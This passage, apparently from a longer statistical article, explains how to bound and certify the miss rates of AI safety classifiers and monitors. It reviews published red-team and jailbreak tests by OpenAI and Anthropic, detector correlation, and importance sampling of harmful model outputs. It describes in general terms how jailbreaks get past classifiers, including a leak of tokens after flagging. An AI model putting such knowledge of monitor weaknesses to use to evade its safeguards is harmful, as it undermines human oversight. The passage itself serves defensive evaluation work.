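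Pasche and colleagues also forecast the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of data for calibration and 38 for testing. At an error rate of 0.0001, the ordinary rule was useless again, while the extreme-value limits were finite and the flow fell outside them no more often than allowed. But that rate allows only 1.4 days of error in 38 years. A method with twice the permitted error rate would have had at most one such day about 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence at the strictest level. They left out the years after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed too much. Harmful requests could change faster than a river, and a tail model does not protect against that.

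Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate a different quantity, the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a request if asked repeatedly. Like a classifier's score, this probability measures how close a request came to causing a failure even when it caused none. They transform the probabilities, fit a straight line relating the ten highest to the logarithm of their rank, and extend the line to larger numbers of requests. Using a straight line assumes a shape of zero instead of estimating it.

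They generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

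Another of their tests measures something closer to a miss rate. They forecast how many requests would exceed a fixed danger level, set high enough that the evaluation set would normally contain fewer than one such request. Their forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average. A log-normal model fitted to all the scores, which many statisticians might reasonably try first, was off by a factor of 2,000 or more.

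An error of a factor of six or seven is good for a forecast, but too large to certify a miss rate of 0.0001. Jones and colleagues also assume that future requests resemble the tested ones, and they leave uncertainty estimates to future work. Their method suits a team that needs a rough idea of its miss rate before planning a test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such forecasts that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, because an underestimate can conceal a real failure while an overestimate leads to unnecessary auditing.

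### Using prior knowledge

A team usually knows something about its classifier before the test. It may have built several similar classifiers that performed well, or the classifier may sit behind a simple rule that engineers have checked line by line. Bayesian statistics can use such knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which spreads probability over all possible miss rates. When the test finds few or no misses, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

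Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief from the assessor, such as "I am 50% sure that the miss rate is at most 0.00001". Many prior distributions fit that belief, and the method reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) credits the approach to work on safety-critical software by Bishop and colleagues (2011) and by Strigini and Povyakalo (2013).

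Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, prove what the worst prior looks like. Let θ be the belief that the miss rate is at most ε, and let α be the target, which is higher than ε. After n examples with no misses, the worst case puts

- probability θ on a miss rate of exactly ε, because this is the rate within the trusted range that makes a clean test least likely
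- probability 1 − θ on a miss rate just above α, because this is the unacceptable rate that makes a clean test most likely.

Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest possible confidence that the miss rate is at most α:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − α)^n]

If θ = 50%, ε = 0.00001 and α = 0.0001, then after 1,000 clean examples (1 − ε)^n is 0.990 and (1 − α)^n is 0.905, so the confidence is 0.990/(0.990 + 0.905), or 52%. That is barely above the initial 50%, because a classifier at the target would also be likely to pass 1,000 examples. The confidence rises to 71% after 10,000 clean examples and 94% after 30,000.

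| Clean harmful examples | Prior belief 10% | Prior belief 50% | Prior belief 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 52% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 71% | 96% |
| 30,000 | 62% | 94% | 99% |
| Examples needed for 95% | about 57,100 | about 32,700 | about 8,300 |

The Bayesian method needs fewer examples than the classical 29,956 only if the assessor's prior belief that the classifier is acceptable is above about 56%. The classical 95% means that an unacceptable classifier passes at most 5% of the time, while the Bayesian 95% is the assessor's probability that this classifier is acceptable. Most people want to know the Bayesian probability, but it is only as reliable as the prior belief. After 10,000 examples with no misses, it could be 21% or 96%, depending on that belief.

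Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical test needs 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that no amount of clean testing supports a claim stricter than the original belief. An assessor who starts with a belief about a miss rate of 0.00001 can't support a claim of 0.000001, even after a billion clean examples.

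A failure greatly increases the testing this method requires. With one death, a 90% prior belief and a somewhat stricter target, Zhao and colleagues needed 3.9 billion miles, compared with 243 million for the classical test. After a failure, the worst prior puts that 90% on the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible. A failure would be very unlikely at that rate, so it becomes strong evidence that the car is unsafe. For a classifier, if the assessor sets no lower limit on the plausible miss rate, a single miss reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. Stating a limit above zero in advance prevents this, and is reasonable because some misses are almost certainly unavoidable.

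Salako and Muhammad warn that a prior can be conservative for one claim and optimistic for another. The worst prior for "the miss rate is at most 0.0001" isn't the worst for "the next 10,000 harmful inputs will all be caught", so a team has to repeat the calculation for each claim. They also recall that small departures from independent tests can greatly change the results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates, under several partial beliefs, how confidence in a limit of 0.0001 grows with clean tests that may be correlated. It finds that confidence can approach 100% even after some failures, if enough further testing follows.

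The hard part is defending the starting belief. The best support is a track record, but hardly any team has one, because showing that even one earlier classifier had a miss rate below 0.00001 takes about 300,000 harmful examples with no misses. A belief based on the classifier's design needs the same scrutiny. If a reviewer would accept a starting belief of 50% but not 90%, the team should report the result for both.

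### Combining several detectors

Many services run more than one detector and block an input if any of them flags it. With two detectors, a harmful input gets through only if both miss it:

joint miss rate = first detector's miss rate × share of its misses that the second also misses

A team can certify a 1% miss rate for each of two detectors by testing each on 299 harmful examples with no misses. If the detectors' misses are independent, the second misses 1% of what the first misses, and the joint miss rate is 0.0001. Combining detectors therefore seems to avoid the need for a larger sample, but this depends on the independence assumption.

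But if the second detector misses 10% of what the first misses, the joint rate is 0.1%, ten times higher. A weak correlation of 0.09 between the two detectors' misses is enough to cause this. In the worst case, the second detector misses everything the first does, and the joint rate is 1%.

Some dependence is likely because two detectors trained on similar data share blind spots. A request disguised as a homework question may get past both, just as the separately written programs in Butler and Finelli's paper tended to fail together. Detectors that use different information, such as the text of a request and the history of the account that sent it, are more likely to be independent, but their independence still needs evidence.

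Testing whether two detectors miss independently takes about as many harmful examples as testing the pair directly. To show that the second detector misses at most 1% of the first one's misses, the team needs 299 harmful inputs that the first missed, and the second must catch all of them. The first misses only one in 100, so finding 299 takes about 29,900 random harmful examples. Testing the pair as a single classifier takes 29,956 and requires no assumption about how the detectors relate to each other.

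A smaller sample can still expose a bad assumption, such as that two detectors miss inputs independently. Among 3,000 harmful examples, two independent detectors with 1% miss rates would both miss 0.3 examples on average. If the second detector misses 10% of the examples the first one misses, the average is 3. Two or three joint misses would be a clear warning, while zero would support a joint miss rate of 0.001 but not a lower one.

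Extreme value theory has a measure of this dependence, called the tail dependence coefficient. Suppose that a team lowers both thresholds until each detector misses a share s of harmful inputs, and divides the joint miss rate by s. The coefficient is the limit of this ratio as s shrinks to zero, and Engelke and colleagues use it to separate two kinds of behaviour. If it is 0.1, lowering both miss rates to 0.1% gives a joint rate of about one in 10,000, whereas under independence it would be one in a million. If it is 0, the joint rate falls faster than the individual rates, though not necessarily as fast as under independence. A team could estimate the ratio where misses are common, at values of s such as 10%, 5% and 2%, and assume that the trend continues. This is another tail assumption, with the same weakness for kinds of harm missing from the sample.

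A second detector also adds false alarms. If each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the pair's rate can be as high as 2%.

### Weighted examples

Importance sampling draws rare events more often than they naturally occur and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a harmful event has a probability of 0.01% under the distribution that matters, and a team can draw from another distribution where its probability is 1%. If each harmful example is 100 times as likely in the second distribution, each one counts as 1/100. In 10,000 draws the team sees about 100 events, which together count as one, so the estimate is about 0.01%, with a standard error of about a tenth of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would produce one event on average in the same number of draws, with a standard error as large as the estimate.

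Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use this to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. The weights are exact, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it could write next, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer under each distribution. To make harmful answers more common, they shift the model's internal activity in a direction that makes it less likely to refuse. They blend the altered model with the original, or let the original take over after the first few words, so that the answers stay close to what the original would write.

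They tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Their estimates from 1,000 weighted answers mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones, and they report estimating probabilities near 0.0001 from 500 answers. Another classifier labelled the harmful answers, so the estimates leave out any harm it fails to recognise.

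The estimates are unbiased as long as the altered distribution can produce everything that the original can, but nearly every individual estimate can still be too low. Suppose that some kind of harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.000001 in the altered one. With 500 draws, the team would see none of these answers in 99.95% of attempts, so its estimate would be too low. In the remaining attempts, each one would count as 100, which makes the average over all attempts correct. Blending in the original model limits the weights, but the limit applies to each word separately, and the limits multiply to a very large number over a long answer.

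A certificate therefore needs more than an unbiased estimate. If the team knows that every possible miss is at least 100 times as likely in the altered distribution as in the original, 300 draws without a miss are enough to certify 0.0001. The draws show that misses make up at most 1% of the altered distribution, and so at most 0.01% of the original. But no distribution can make every harmful input 100 times more likely, so the team has to know in advance which 1% of them contains all the misses. Stratified sampling of unflagged inputs needs the same kind of assumption.

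Other methods avoid the altered model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original, repeatedly shifting effort towards partial answers that the model's internal signals suggest are likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes breaking a rare event into stages of rising danger. A probability of 0.0001 could be the product of four stages with a probability of 10% each, and a few hundred samples can measure 10% reasonably well. This method may miss an event that skips the intermediate stages, as a tail model misses a cipher request.

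These techniques suit a filter that screens a particular model's answers, because the operator can generate the answers and calculate their probabilities. They don't work as well for users' requests, since nobody knows how likely a user is to write a given sentence, and a result weighted by guesses is only as reliable as the guesses. The choice of request matters even for answers, since Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They apply extreme value theory to the results for tested requests to predict the average and worst cases among untested ones, whereas Jones and colleagues had mostly relied on stand-ins such as the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

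### When the certifier can produce the examples

The shortage disappears if the certifier can make as many positive examples as it likes, from the same source as future cases. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Its system decides whether to certify an image as authentic. The positive examples are AI-generated images, and a miss is one that receives a certificate. The paper calls the miss rate a false-positive rate because it treats a certificate as the positive result.

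The system tries to recreate a suspect image with each image generator on a list. If any generator can reproduce the image closely, the system does not certify it, because someone could have made it that way. If every generator fails, the system certifies the image as authentic relative to that list.

Hashmi and colleagues generate images, score them, and set the threshold so that at most 1% receive a certificate. Because they made the images themselves, the labels are always right and take no extra work, and the team can keep generating until the confidence limit is as tight as it wants. The main constraint is computing time. Scoring one image against one generator takes 11.67 seconds on a single graphics processor, so a test with no misses takes about an hour per generator for a 1% target and about four days for a 0.0001 target. Several processors could share the work, so testing for a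 miss rate of 0.0001 is practical for this source.

The experiments used 1,000 generated images in all and a 1% target. A threshold that lets through ten of 1,000 has a 95% upper limit of 1.7% on its miss rate, so it doesn't certify 1% with high confidence. The high-confidence rule would allow only four misses.

The certificate covers only the generators on the list, and newer ones can reproduce more images. Of 3,000 images from Reddit, a generator from 2022 failed to reproduce 1,116, while generators from 2024 failed on 55 to 79. Hashmi and colleagues therefore record the list of generators and the date with each certificate, so they can withdraw it when a new generator appears.

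They also calibrate against attackers who alter a generated image slightly to avoid detection. They apply the attack to their own calibration images and use the resulting stricter threshold, which rose from 0.0365 to 0.038 for one generator. This covers only the attacks they thought of, and they say a stronger one could exceed the new threshold. It also doesn't cover anyone who retrains a generator.

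One of their tests is less reassuring than it looks. An attacker generated 100 images from a single description and kept the one with the highest score, which was 0.0148, well below the threshold. If these images had been like the calibration set, each would have had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and at least one would have done so about 63% of the time. The description probably produced images that were unusually easy to recreate and similar to one another, so an attacker who tried many descriptions could do much better. At a target miss rate of 0.0001, an attacker making 100 random images would succeed about 1% of the time.

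Harmful text is harder to produce this way. An operator can have a language model write 30,000 requests for dangerous instructions in an afternoon, but people still have to check that each one is harmful, and the requests follow patterns typical of the model that wrote them. Even if the filter missed none of them, the test would certify it only against that model's requests, not real users' requests.

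## Judging a published miss rate

Companies that test safety classifiers usually publish a percentage, such as the share of unsafe conversations a monitor caught, but no certificate. Readers can often work out what the percentage supports by asking these five questions in order.

1. What does the figure count? Rates per query, per answer or per flagged input are not miss rates.
2. How many harmful examples did the team test (n), and how many did the classifier miss (k)? Without both numbers, nobody can calculate an upper limit.
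3. Who chose the threshold, and on what data? If the team tuned it on the test examples, the observed miss rate is too low.
4. Which guarantee does the team claim? It may be an average guarantee, a high-confidence guarantee with a stated δ, or none at all.
5. Which harmful inputs do the examples represent, and how many of them are variations on one another?

The first two questions are often enough to judge a published miss rate. A rate that counts something other than missed harmful inputs is not comparable with the target. A test with fewer than 29,956 harmful examples is too small for a distribution-free certificate of a 0.0001 miss rate at 95% confidence.

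### Published figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies describe their safety tests in documents called system cards. OpenAI's system card for the models o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, is unusual in giving both n and k. Testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological information from the models and marked 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated a monitor that blocks dangerous answers, and it missed 4 of the 309. The card reports a recall of 98.7%, which is an observed miss rate of 1.3%. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 2.9%. If the monitor had caught all 309, the limit would still have been 0.96%, nearly a hundred times 0.01%.

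OpenAI does not state whether it had adjusted the monitor using these conversations. The 309 conversations came from one campaign, and testers tend to repeat approaches that work, so the set probably contains less information than 309 independent examples. But OpenAI calls the set challenging, so typical harmful requests may be easier to catch. The simulation left out attackers who change strategy after being blocked, and OpenAI relies on human monitoring for those.

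OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card (2025) describes a fast classifier that picks out content about biology and a slower reasoning model that then decides whether that content is dangerous. The card reports recalls of 0.960 for the classifier and 0.838 for the reasoning model, but it gives no counts. Figures with three decimal places can come from a small test. The reasoning model's recall and its precision of 0.647 would both fit a test with 105 dangerous examples, in which the model flagged 136 examples and 88 of those were dangerous. The upper limit on its miss rate would then be about 23%, compared with about 17% if the test had a hundred times as many examples and the same recall.

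The two recalls also measure different things. The fast classifier's recall is the share of biology-related content it recognised, and much of that content is harmless. OpenAI tested this classifier on synthetically labelled examples resembling its ordinary traffic, then chose a threshold that gave a recall of at least 0.95, so the reported 0.960 partly reflects that choice. The reasoning model's test set deliberately included attacks that an earlier version had missed, so the model's recall on ordinary dangerous requests may be higher than reported.

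Neither program can block an input alone. The reasoning model checks only the inputs that the fast classifier passes on to it, so a dangerous input gets through a single scan if either program misses it. The pair's miss rate on a given set of inputs is therefore at least as high as the worse program's. But the system scans each conversation at several points, so it has more than one chance to catch a dangerous input.

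*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained to protect its Claude models from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In an automated test with jailbreaks about chemical weapons, the model blocked 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The paper describes a held-out set of 5,681 attempts but doesn't give the exact number that succeeded. If the 95% refers to that whole set, about 284 attempts succeeded and the upper limit on the miss rate is about 5.5%.

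This failure rate covers the model and classifiers together. An attempt counts as blocked if the model refuses or if its answer contains too little harmful detail. All the attempts targeted ten questions about chemical weapons, so many are closely related and the true limit is higher. The team chose thresholds that caught the most attempts in its jailbreak dataset while keeping false alarms within set limits. If that dataset included the test attempts, the 95% is slightly too high.

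*Constitutional Classifiers* also reports a much lower figure: only 0.5% of attacks succeeded against a model with both input and output classifiers, on a random tenth of the prompts written by human testers. But a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of the same prompts. The other 84% would have failed anyway, so they should not count as harmful examples. Dividing 0.5% by 16% gives a miss rate of about 3%.

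The classifiers that those testers attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one tester appear to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. A miss rate measured on the classifier alone would not reveal such an error.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports a vulnerability rate far below 0.0001, but this is not a miss rate. Human testers found two serious vulnerabilities in a newer Anthropic system in 226,000 queries, or about 0.000009 per query, and the binomial formula gives an upper limit of about 0.00003. The numerator counts attack strategies that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The denominator counts every query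 the testers sent, whether or not it could have succeeded. Sending a thousand more pointless queries would lower the rate, and a single successful strategy could get any number of harmful requests through.

Cunningham and colleagues use the rate to compare systems that received different amounts of testing. The older system had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, about twice the newer one's rate, but the difference could be due to chance. If both systems had the same rate and vulnerabilities turned up independently, the newer one would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities found in total about 25% of the time. The team set both systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and did not aim for any particular miss rate.

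| Test | Misses k | Harmful examples n | Observed miss rate | 95% upper limit | Limit compared with 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini monitor | 4 | 309 | 1.3% | 2.9% | about 290 times |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, biology classifier | not given | not given | 4.0% of biology content | cannot be calculated | unknown |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, reasoning model | not given | not given | 16.2% | cannot be calculated | unknown |
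| *Constitutional Classifiers*, automated jailbreaks | not given | 5,681, if the figure covers the whole set | about 5% | about 5.5% | about 550 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues, newer system | not given (2 vulnerabilities) | not given (226,000 queries) | not reported | cannot be calculated | unknown |

### What a clean red-team result can prove

Kaur applies the binomial formula to language models tested with sets of harmful prompts, counting harmful answers instead of misses. Kaur is the paper's only author and works at APIsec, a security company. Readers can check the arithmetic because the paper gives the formulas and links to its code. Kaur claims no new mathematics, since the main formula comes from the 1983 paper on the rule of three.

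A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, gives a limit of 0.57%. The largest of the eight public test sets in the paper has 2,100 questions, and a clean run on it gives a limit of 0.14%, or one in 701. Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given rate of harmful answers would produce a clean run by luck.

| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
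|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.0001 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.00001 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that answers one harmful prompt in 10,000 would therefore get a clean result on the largest test set 81% of the time.

Kaur then asks how much a result should change someone's mind. The paper compares two possible rates, one half the other, using a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one. For a clean run of 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is

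(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 = 0.77

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the higher one at 44%, only slightly below the 50% they started with. A single harmful answer in 520 gives a ratio of 1.54 and raises that chance to 61%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, a run with no harmful answers gives a ratio of 0.07 and lowers the chance of the higher rate to about 7%.

Kaur concludes that a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than one harmful answer when the higher of the two rates being compared is above about 0.13%, and weaker when it is below. But above about 0.27%, one harmful answer also favours the lower rate, since the higher rate would usually have produced more. The two results therefore favour different rates, with the clean result being the stronger evidence, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

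By the same calculation, a minimum-size certificate, with no misses on 29,956 harmful examples, favours a miss rate of 0.00005 over 0.0001 by only about 4.5 to 1. By Kaur's formula, a ratio of 100 to 1 would take 92,097 examples with no misses.

The formula also covers testers who adapt their attacks. Kaur treats a whole campaign as one trial, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. Counting the 226,000 queries in Anthropic's test as independent trials would therefore greatly overstate the evidence. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how often it would succeed against systems known to be safe or unsafe. If it would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a failure favours safety by 9 to 1. If it would instead break 85% of the safe ones, a failure favours safety by only 1.5 to 1. To measure these rates, a company needs to run the campaign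 against a system it knows is unsafe.

Kaur uses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 to show why it matters whether a miss rate is per prompt or per response. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts and judged its response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of them. The two-sided 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. Users receive single responses, so the rate per response is what matters to them.

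In a preliminary review of nine public documents about large models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one rate of harmful behaviour reported with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the nine gave enough information to adjust for related examples. The review did not include the o3 and o4-mini card, which gives both numbers for its monitor.

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields. The most useful ones for a miss rate are:

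- the type of harm and the threat it stands for
- the unit of a trial, such as a prompt or a whole campaign
- the exact number of trials and of harmful outcomes, in the same unit
- the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between related prompts
- the exact upper limit, and a second limit that allows for that correlation
- the strongest claim that the test supports
- how the test prompts differ from real use, and how results change with new kinds of attack.

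A report on a classifier would also need to describe how the team set the threshold. The template has no field for this because a model's answers have no threshold.

Information about the test prompts matters because public test sets can differ from real use. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. On a measure of text similarity, prompts from the test sets scored 0.18 to 0.19 against one another but less than 0.06 against the real questions. The test sets therefore differ from ordinary use, but they may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

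### A surgical check with few unsafe examples

*When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) reports enough detail to answer all five questions. It studies software that analyzes video of gallbladder operations. Before cutting, a surgeon should establish the "critical view of safety", three visible signs that the right structures are about to be clipped. The software examines the 90 seconds before the first clip and either confirms the view or prompts the surgeon to check. A video without the view corresponds to a harmful example, and a false confirmation corresponds to a miss.

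Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video, and the majority decided whether it showed the view. Of the 495 training videos without the view, 135 had been accepted by one of the three experts. Xiang and colleagues call these videos disputed. Disputed videos look the most like good ones, so a threshold that limits the average error rate tends to make its errors on them. Xiang and colleagues prove that, if the panel is drawn at random from the pool, the rule that confirms the most good videos at a given average error rate also makes the most errors on disputed ones.

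Their remedy is to apply the high-confidence rule to several groups and use the strictest threshold. One group is all videos without the view, another is the disputed ones, and six more are defined by equipment vendor or country. A further test limits confirmations that come before the view is visible. The target is 10% for each, and δ is also 10%. At that δ, a group needs at least 22 videos for a 10% target, 45 for 5%, 230 for 1% and 23,025 for 0.01%. At the 10% target, the rule allows at most eight false confirmations among the 135 disputed videos.

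Xiang and colleagues compared the rules on the 700 training videos by calibrating on four-fifths of them and testing on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth was held out. They also drew 1,000 random calibration samples from the same videos to see how often a rule exceeded at least one of the 10% limits. The table gives results for their main scoring model.

| Rule for setting the threshold | False confirmations, all videos without the view | False confirmations, disputed videos | Good videos confirmed on time | Samples that exceeded a limit |
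|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score of 0.5 | 5.7% | 14.8% | 25.4% | not calculated |
| Best balance of the two kinds of error (Youden's threshold) | 31.9% | 56.3% | 35.1% | not calculated |
| Average rule, all videos together | 9.9% | 20.7% | 33.2% | 100% |
| High-confidence rule, all videos together | 8.1% | 17.8% | 33.2% | 100% |
| Average rule, strictest group | 3.4% | 10.4% | 18.0% | 32% |
| High-confidence rule, strictest group | 1.6% | 5.2% | 10.7% | 1.6% |

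Higher confidence alone did not protect the disputed videos, because the limit still applied only to all the videos together. A rule based on average error still falsely confirmed 16% to 19% of the disputed videos, even when it gave errors on them 5 or 11 times as much weight.

Before downloading the labels of the 300 test videos, Xiang and colleagues fixed the protocol, code and thresholds and recorded a digital fingerprint of the files so that any later change could be detected. They then ran the test once. No outside body timestamped the record, so readers have to trust the team about when it was made.

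The main endpoint had two parts. The first tested whether the average rule would falsely confirm more than 10% of disputed videos. It falsely confirmed 8 of 39, or 20.5%, although its overall rate was close to the target at 25 of 238. If the true rate were 10%, the probability of eight or more false confirmations would be 3.7%, so this part succeeded. The second tested whether the new rule would show evidence of exceeding 10%. It showed no such evidence. It falsely confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed videos and 7 of all 238, and prematurely confirmed 2 of 62 good videos.

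Other endpoints gave weaker results. The average rule confirmed 7 of the 62 good videos too early, which was inconclusive. The new rule falsely confirmed 5 of 36 videos from one equipment vendor, with an upper limit of 27%. A second scoring model confirmed 13 good videos on time, compared with 6 for the main model, but Xiang and colleagues treat this as exploratory because the second model depended indirectly on the calibration labels.

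Finding no evidence that a rate exceeds 10% does not certify that it is below 10%. The 2 false confirmations among the 39 disputed videos give an upper limit of 15.3%. Certifying a rate below 10% with so few videos would have required no false confirmations, since even one gives an upper limit of 11.6%. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and calculate that their test had only a 38% chance of detecting a true rate of 20%.

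The assurance therefore depends on the calibration, whose assumptions held only approximately. Videos from the same hospital are related, and among videos without the view, 27% were disputed in training but 16% in the test. As a check, Xiang and colleagues left each vendor and country out of the calibration in turn. The new rule falsely confirmed 5% of the disputed videos in the groups left out, compared with 21% for the average rule.

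In the final test, the new rule confirmed 10% of good videos on time, while the average rule confirmed 35%. Seven of the new rule's 15 confirmations were false. Those seven were 2.9% of the 238 videos without the view, but 47% of the confirmations. A surgeon who sees a confirmation needs to know the share of confirmations that are false, which the rule does not limit and which depends on how many videos show the view.
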